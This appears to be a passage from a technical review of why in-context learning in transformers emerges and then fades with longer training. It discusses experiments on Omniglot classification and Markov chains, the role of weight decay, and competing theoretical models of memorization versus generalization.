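Varying width alone is a poor test because it changes storage capacity, learning speed and any preference for simple solutions at once. Varying the length of training at each width would separate these better. If storage capacity is limited, T\* should stop rising after enough training, at a level that increases with width. If complexity alone delays memorization, T\* should keep rising with training at every width. Memorization takes longest for task pools just below a storage limit, so researchers would have to extrapolate the level at which T\* stops rising.

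## Why general in-context learning fades with more training

Whether T\* keeps rising with longer training depends on why a network that has learned the general solution later stops using it. The best-documented case is in image classification.

### The fade in long training runs

In *The Transient Nature of Emergent In-Context Learning in Transformers*, Singh, Chan and colleagues (2023) used the Omniglot characters, with T = 1,600 classes and 20 images per class. Each training prompt showed eight labelled images followed by a query image, whose label the network had to predict. Three of the eight came from the query's class and three from one other class, so repeating the most common label did not work. Every class kept its label throughout training. The network could therefore answer every prompt either by in-context learning, copying the label of the images most like the query, or by in-weights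 learning, recalling the label of the query's class.

Two tests distinguished in-context learning from in-weights learning. The in-context test randomly assigned the labels 0 and 1 to two classes in each prompt, so remembered labels were useless and guessing scored 50%. The in-weights test left the query's class out of the prompt.

The default network had 12 layers and 64-dimensional embeddings. Stephanie Chan, Santoro and colleagues had trained it in 2022 for 500,000 steps, after which in-context learning looked permanent. Singh and colleagues trained it for up to 50 million steps. Accuracy on the in-context test peaked some time after step 500,000, then slowly declined, while accuracy on the in-weights test gradually rose. The training loss kept falling and accuracy on training prompts was 100%, so the training curves did not show the decline in in-context learning.

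They varied the setup in several ways:

- Depth had no consistent effect. An 18-layer network peaked lower than the 12-layer one, and both declined at similar rates.
- More classes gave a higher peak and a slower decline. With the total fixed at 256,000 images, 12,800 classes of 20 images preserved in-context learning much better than 1,600 classes of 160.
- When some classes were much more common than others, following Zipf's law with exponent 1, the peak came far later. With exponent 2, in-context learning never appeared.
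- Replacing the images with token embeddings from the LLaMA language models made in-context learning fade sooner.

Weight decay on all the weights, if not too strong, stopped the decline in in-context learning through the end of training. In-weights accuracy rose and then fell instead, and the researchers concluded that the in-context solution needs smaller weights. Decay on the attention layers alone did not prevent the fade, but decay on the MLPs or the image encoder reduced it. This fits the idea that the MLPs store the labels.

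### A slower predictor with a lower loss

Park and colleagues used Markov chains to track what replaces in-context learning, which classification does not show directly. They could do this because they could write down all four candidate predictors. They trained two-layer transformers on pools of 4 to 2,048 chains, with sequences of 512 tokens. With 128 chains, the error on new chains dropped sharply after about 600 steps, when the induction head formed, then rose again while the error on seen chains kept falling.

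At each saved point in training, they approximated the network's predictions by a weighted average of the four predictors:

$$p_{\text{network}}\approx\sum_{a}w_a\,p_a,\qquad w_a\ge0,\quad \sum_a w_a=1 .$$

The weights were fitted only on sequences from seen chains, but they also predicted the rise in error on new chains. During the fade, weight moved gradually from the transition generalizer to the transition memorizer, which has a lower training loss but takes longer to learn. The fit describes this shift but doesn't explain why the memorizer is slower to learn.

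Their evidence from inside the network supports this. Each neuron in the last MLP pushes the output towards some distribution over next tokens. They found neurons whose distributions closely matched rows of the stored transition tables after the network had returned to memorizing, but not during the general stage.

The returning memorizer can do worse on new chains than a predictor that ignores the prompt. With 90 free probabilities per chain, the nearest stored chain tends to be a worse guess than the average of all stored chains. Longer prompts therefore only make the memorizer worse, as in regression.

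Transience occurred mainly between 32 and 1,024 chains, but this range shifted in a larger network. When Park and colleagues increased the width from 64 to 256, the general stage appeared only with 1,024 or more chains, a 16-fold increase in the minimum. The wider network had about 16 times as many weights and, because they kept total computation constant, trained for about one sixteenth as many steps, but it still memorized more easily.

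In the 2023 classification experiments, greater width instead made in-context learning last longer. Width helped networks trained on prompts solvable only from the weights, but did not consistently help those trained on prompts solvable only in context. Singh and colleagues inferred that the two strategies compete for room in the vectors that pass between layers, and that a wider network reduces this competition. The two results have not been reconciled, and the effect of width on how quickly in-context learning fades may depend on the task.

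### A late strategy that still reads the prompt

In 2025, Singh and colleagues reproduced the fade in the two-layer, attention-only network described earlier, with 12,800 classes and only two labelled images per prompt. The strategy that replaced in-context learning relied on both recall and the labels in the prompt. When the correct label was missing from the prompt, the network named the query's class only 0.08% of the time, even in a run 16 times as long as the main one. Guessing would give 0.008%. When the correct label was attached to the wrong image, the network still chose it over the other label 98.7% of the time.

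They call this *context-constrained in-weights learning*. The weights store which label belongs to which class, and the second-layer attention heads search the prompt for that label and copy it. The in-weights test of 2023 could not detect this strategy because it removed the correct label from the prompt.

Swapping the two labels in the prompt showed which strategy controlled the output. In-context learning changes the network's answer to match the swap, while the late strategy leaves it unchanged. Both strategies were present between about 3 million and 20 million training prompts, and the balance shifted steadily towards the late one.

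The first-layer heads cause the switch by changing what they attend to. During in-context learning, they are part of an induction head and attend from each label to the image before it. Later, they attend from each label to itself, and the second layer finds labels by their identity. When Singh and colleagues put the final second layer into earlier versions of the network, in-context learning rose and fell in almost the same way. When they froze the first layer partway through training, the network's behavior stopped changing.

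### Help and competition between strategies

The shared second layer also helps in-context learning appear. On prompts with randomly reassigned labels, which only in-context learning can solve, a new network stayed at a high loss for a long time. It learned quickly when its second layer was copied from the end of the ordinary run and frozen.

That second layer might have helped because it had been through an in-context stage. Another experiment therefore used second layers from a network trained only on prompts that require the late strategy. Layers taken after about 10 million to 32 million training prompts enabled in-context learning, while earlier and later ones did not. A half-developed late strategy therefore contains a part that in-context learning can use, but a fully developed one is too specialized for it to use.

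In-context learning and the late strategy compete for the first layer, whose heads have to attend either to the previous token or to the current one. Once the late strategy had fully formed, further training on ordinary prompts never produced in-context learning. The two strategies also help each other unequally. When Singh and colleagues prevented the first layer from attending to the previous token, in-context learning never appeared, but the late strategy developed on nearly the same schedule, so in-context learning was not a necessary step towards it.

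They summarized these interactions in a small mathematical model. Let the vector $p$ stand for the part that only in-context learning uses, $q$ for the part that only the late strategy uses, and $b$ and $c$ for the shared parts. Stars mark the correct values. The loss is

$$\mathcal L=\Big(\lVert p^*\!\otimes b^*\!\otimes c^*-p\otimes b\otimes c\rVert^2+\mu\Big)\,\lVert q^*\!\otimes b^*\!\otimes c^*-q\otimes b\otimes c\rVert^2+\alpha\,\lVert p\otimes q\rVert^2 .$$

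The symbol ⊗ denotes the array of all products of the vectors' entries, so each strategy works only if all three of its parts are right. Learning $b$ and $c$ for one strategy helps the other. The term with α penalizes having both $p$ and $q$. The constant μ is an error that in-context learning cannot remove, so the late strategy is better in the long run. In the simulations, $q$ had 160 entries and the other vectors had 20, which made the late strategy slower to learn.

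A version with single numbers shows how the fade follows. Set $b$ and $c$ to their correct values, let the correct $p$ and $q$ both be 1, and use μ = α = 0.1, as in the simulations. The loss becomes

$$\big((1-p)^2+0.1\big)(1-q)^2+0.1\,p^2q^2 .$$

After in-context learning has formed, $p=1$ and $q=0$, and the loss is 0.1. With $p$ fixed at 1, the best value of $q$ is μ/(μ+α) = 0.5. With $q$ fixed at 0.5, the best $p$ falls to 0.91, which raises the best $q$ to 0.57. Repeating these steps leads to $p=0$ and $q=1$, where the loss is zero. With μ = 0, the loss is already zero at the starting point, so further training has no loss left to reduce.

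If the model is right, removing μ should make in-context learning last. In the ordinary data, the prompt contains a different image of the query's class, so the match is imperfect. Singh and colleagues replaced that image with an exact copy of the query image, and in-context learning then persisted in the two-layer network. It also showed no sign of declining in the 12-layer network of 2023, but that evidence is weaker because in-context learning had not fully faded in the comparison run with ordinary images.

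The small network showed the effect only with learned position embeddings. When the researchers added MLPs, in-context learning in one setting faded and then came back.

### Where the models disagree

The models in the earlier sections give different reasons for the end of the general stage.

| Account | Why the general stage ends | Effect of a larger pool | When it never ends |
|---|---|---|---|
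| Race between circuits | weight decay shrinks the attention readout after the MLP has memorized | lasts longer | without that decay, or when the MLP cannot store the pool |
| Kernel regression | the model learns higher-degree terms | little effect on timing | never-ending only for an infinite pool |
| Topic model | the corpus contains enough tokens to determine every topic | length proportional to T | only if the corpus stays too small |
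| Fit against complexity | the advantage in loss outweighs the extra complexity | grows faster than T | no finite pool, but the wait has no upper limit |
| Markov chains | a slower memorizing circuit reaches a lower loss | wait diverges near 7,000 chains | above about 7,000 chains |
| Shared circuits | the late strategy has a lower loss | lasts longer | when the in-context match is exact |

The race model seems to conflict with the 2023 experiments. In Nguyen and Reddy's model, in-context learning fades only if weight decay is stronger on the attention readout than on the MLP, but Singh and colleagues saw it fade with no weight decay. The prompts probably explain the difference. Nguyen and Reddy's prompts contain an exact copy of the query, so only a penalty on the weights can make in-context learning worse than memorizing. If the prompt instead contains a different image of the same class,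 in-context learning leaves some loss, so it can fade without a penalty. The experiment with exact copies supports this explanation, because in-context learning lasted there, as the race model predicts for a network without weight decay.

Turnbull and Simon's kernel model needs neither weight decay nor separate circuits to explain the fading. Its general solution is the early, low-degree part of the memorizing one, so in this account there is no second strategy that could develop alone. In the 2025 blocking experiment, however, the late strategy did develop without in-context learning, which does not fit this account. The minimal Markov-chain model of Gibson and colleagues also memorized, even though it could not form an induction head. Nobody has tried blocking the general solution in regression, where the kernel model is meant to apply, to see whether memorization still occurs.

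The topic model's window widens with T, which agrees with the slower fade for more classes. But the amount of data cannot have set the timing in the 2023 experiments. Each of the 32,000 images had been the query about 500 times by step 500,000, before in-context learning had peaked. Cagnetta and Christensen calculate how much data a good learner needs, and these networks needed far more.

The remaining disagreement is whether the network always memorizes eventually. It does in the trade-off models of Wurgaft and colleagues and of Carroll and colleagues, but the Markov-chain estimate gives a T above which it never does. Settling this requires separating three questions: whether the memorizing solution has the lower loss, whether training reaches it in a practical time, and whether the network can store it.

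### Does the memorizing solution have the lower loss?

In regression, Markov chains and the topic model, the memorizing predictor has the lower loss by construction. In classification, which strategy has the lower loss depends on how closely the prompt matches the query, so it has to be measured. One way is to train separate networks on prompts that allow only one strategy and compare their losses, as Chan and colleagues did. The comparison should include strategies that combine stored labels with the prompt, because a test of pure recall would have almost entirely missed the late-training strategy reported in 2025.

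The comparison between in-context learning and memorizing should also include any weight penalty. In the race model with λ = 0.001, the readout weight settles at about 5.2 before the MLP has memorized much. The remaining error is about 0.005 and the penalty about 0.014, for a total of 0.019, while a network that has memorized the pool can bring both close to zero. The penalty in this model applies only to the attention part and favors memorizing, whereas in the 2023 experiments it applied to all the weights and apparently favored in-context learning. Weight decay can therefore cause the fade in one setup and prevent it in another.

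### Does training reach it?

A lower loss does not guarantee that gradient descent will reach that solution. Testing whether it does requires measuring how long the general stage lasts for many pool sizes, in runs long enough to see it end and with a learning rate that does not fall to zero. The measurement must also cover the right pool sizes. The table compares three possible laws for this duration in Markov chains: proportional to T, as a window like the topic model's would suggest; proportional to T², which the trade-off formula can give for some fitted parameters; and the diverging law of Gibson and colleagues.

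| Wait until memorization | Increase from 1,000 to 4,000 chains | Increase from 3,500 to 6,300 chains |
|---|---|---|
| proportional to T | 4-fold | 1.8-fold |
| proportional to T² | 16-fold | 3.2-fold |
| proportional to 1/(7,000 − T)² | 4-fold | 25-fold |

The diverging law looks the same as proportionality up to 4,000 chains. Only runs with pool sizes close to the supposed limit can distinguish them, and those runs take the longest. The networks that Park and colleagues trained on 2,048 chains were still generalizing after about 108,000 steps. Under the diverging law, they should take only about 1.5 times as long to memorize as networks trained on 1,024 chains, so extending the 2,048-chain runs would test the law with little extra compute.

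The same caution applies to the regression networks of Raventós and colleagues that never faded during training.

### Can the network hold it?

A more direct test of the storage limit than a diverging wait would be to train a network on 3,500 chains until it memorizes them, then gradually add chains until the pool passes 7,000 and continue training. If the training loss stays below that of the transition generalizer, the network can store the larger pool, and slow learning caused the apparent limit. If the loss rises to the generalizer's level and the induction head returns, a storage limit becomes much more likely, though the failure of one training procedure could not prove it.

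The 2025 experiments show that such a test is feasible, since networks that started with a fully formed late strategy kept it when Singh and colleagues switched them to ordinary data. Repeating the test at several widths would show whether the limit changes with network size, as a storage limit should. Width also matters for interpreting a positive result, because Gibson and colleagues found that a sufficiently wide task recognition head can itself estimate transitions from the prompt. The test must therefore also check that the network does worse on new chains than on seen ones.
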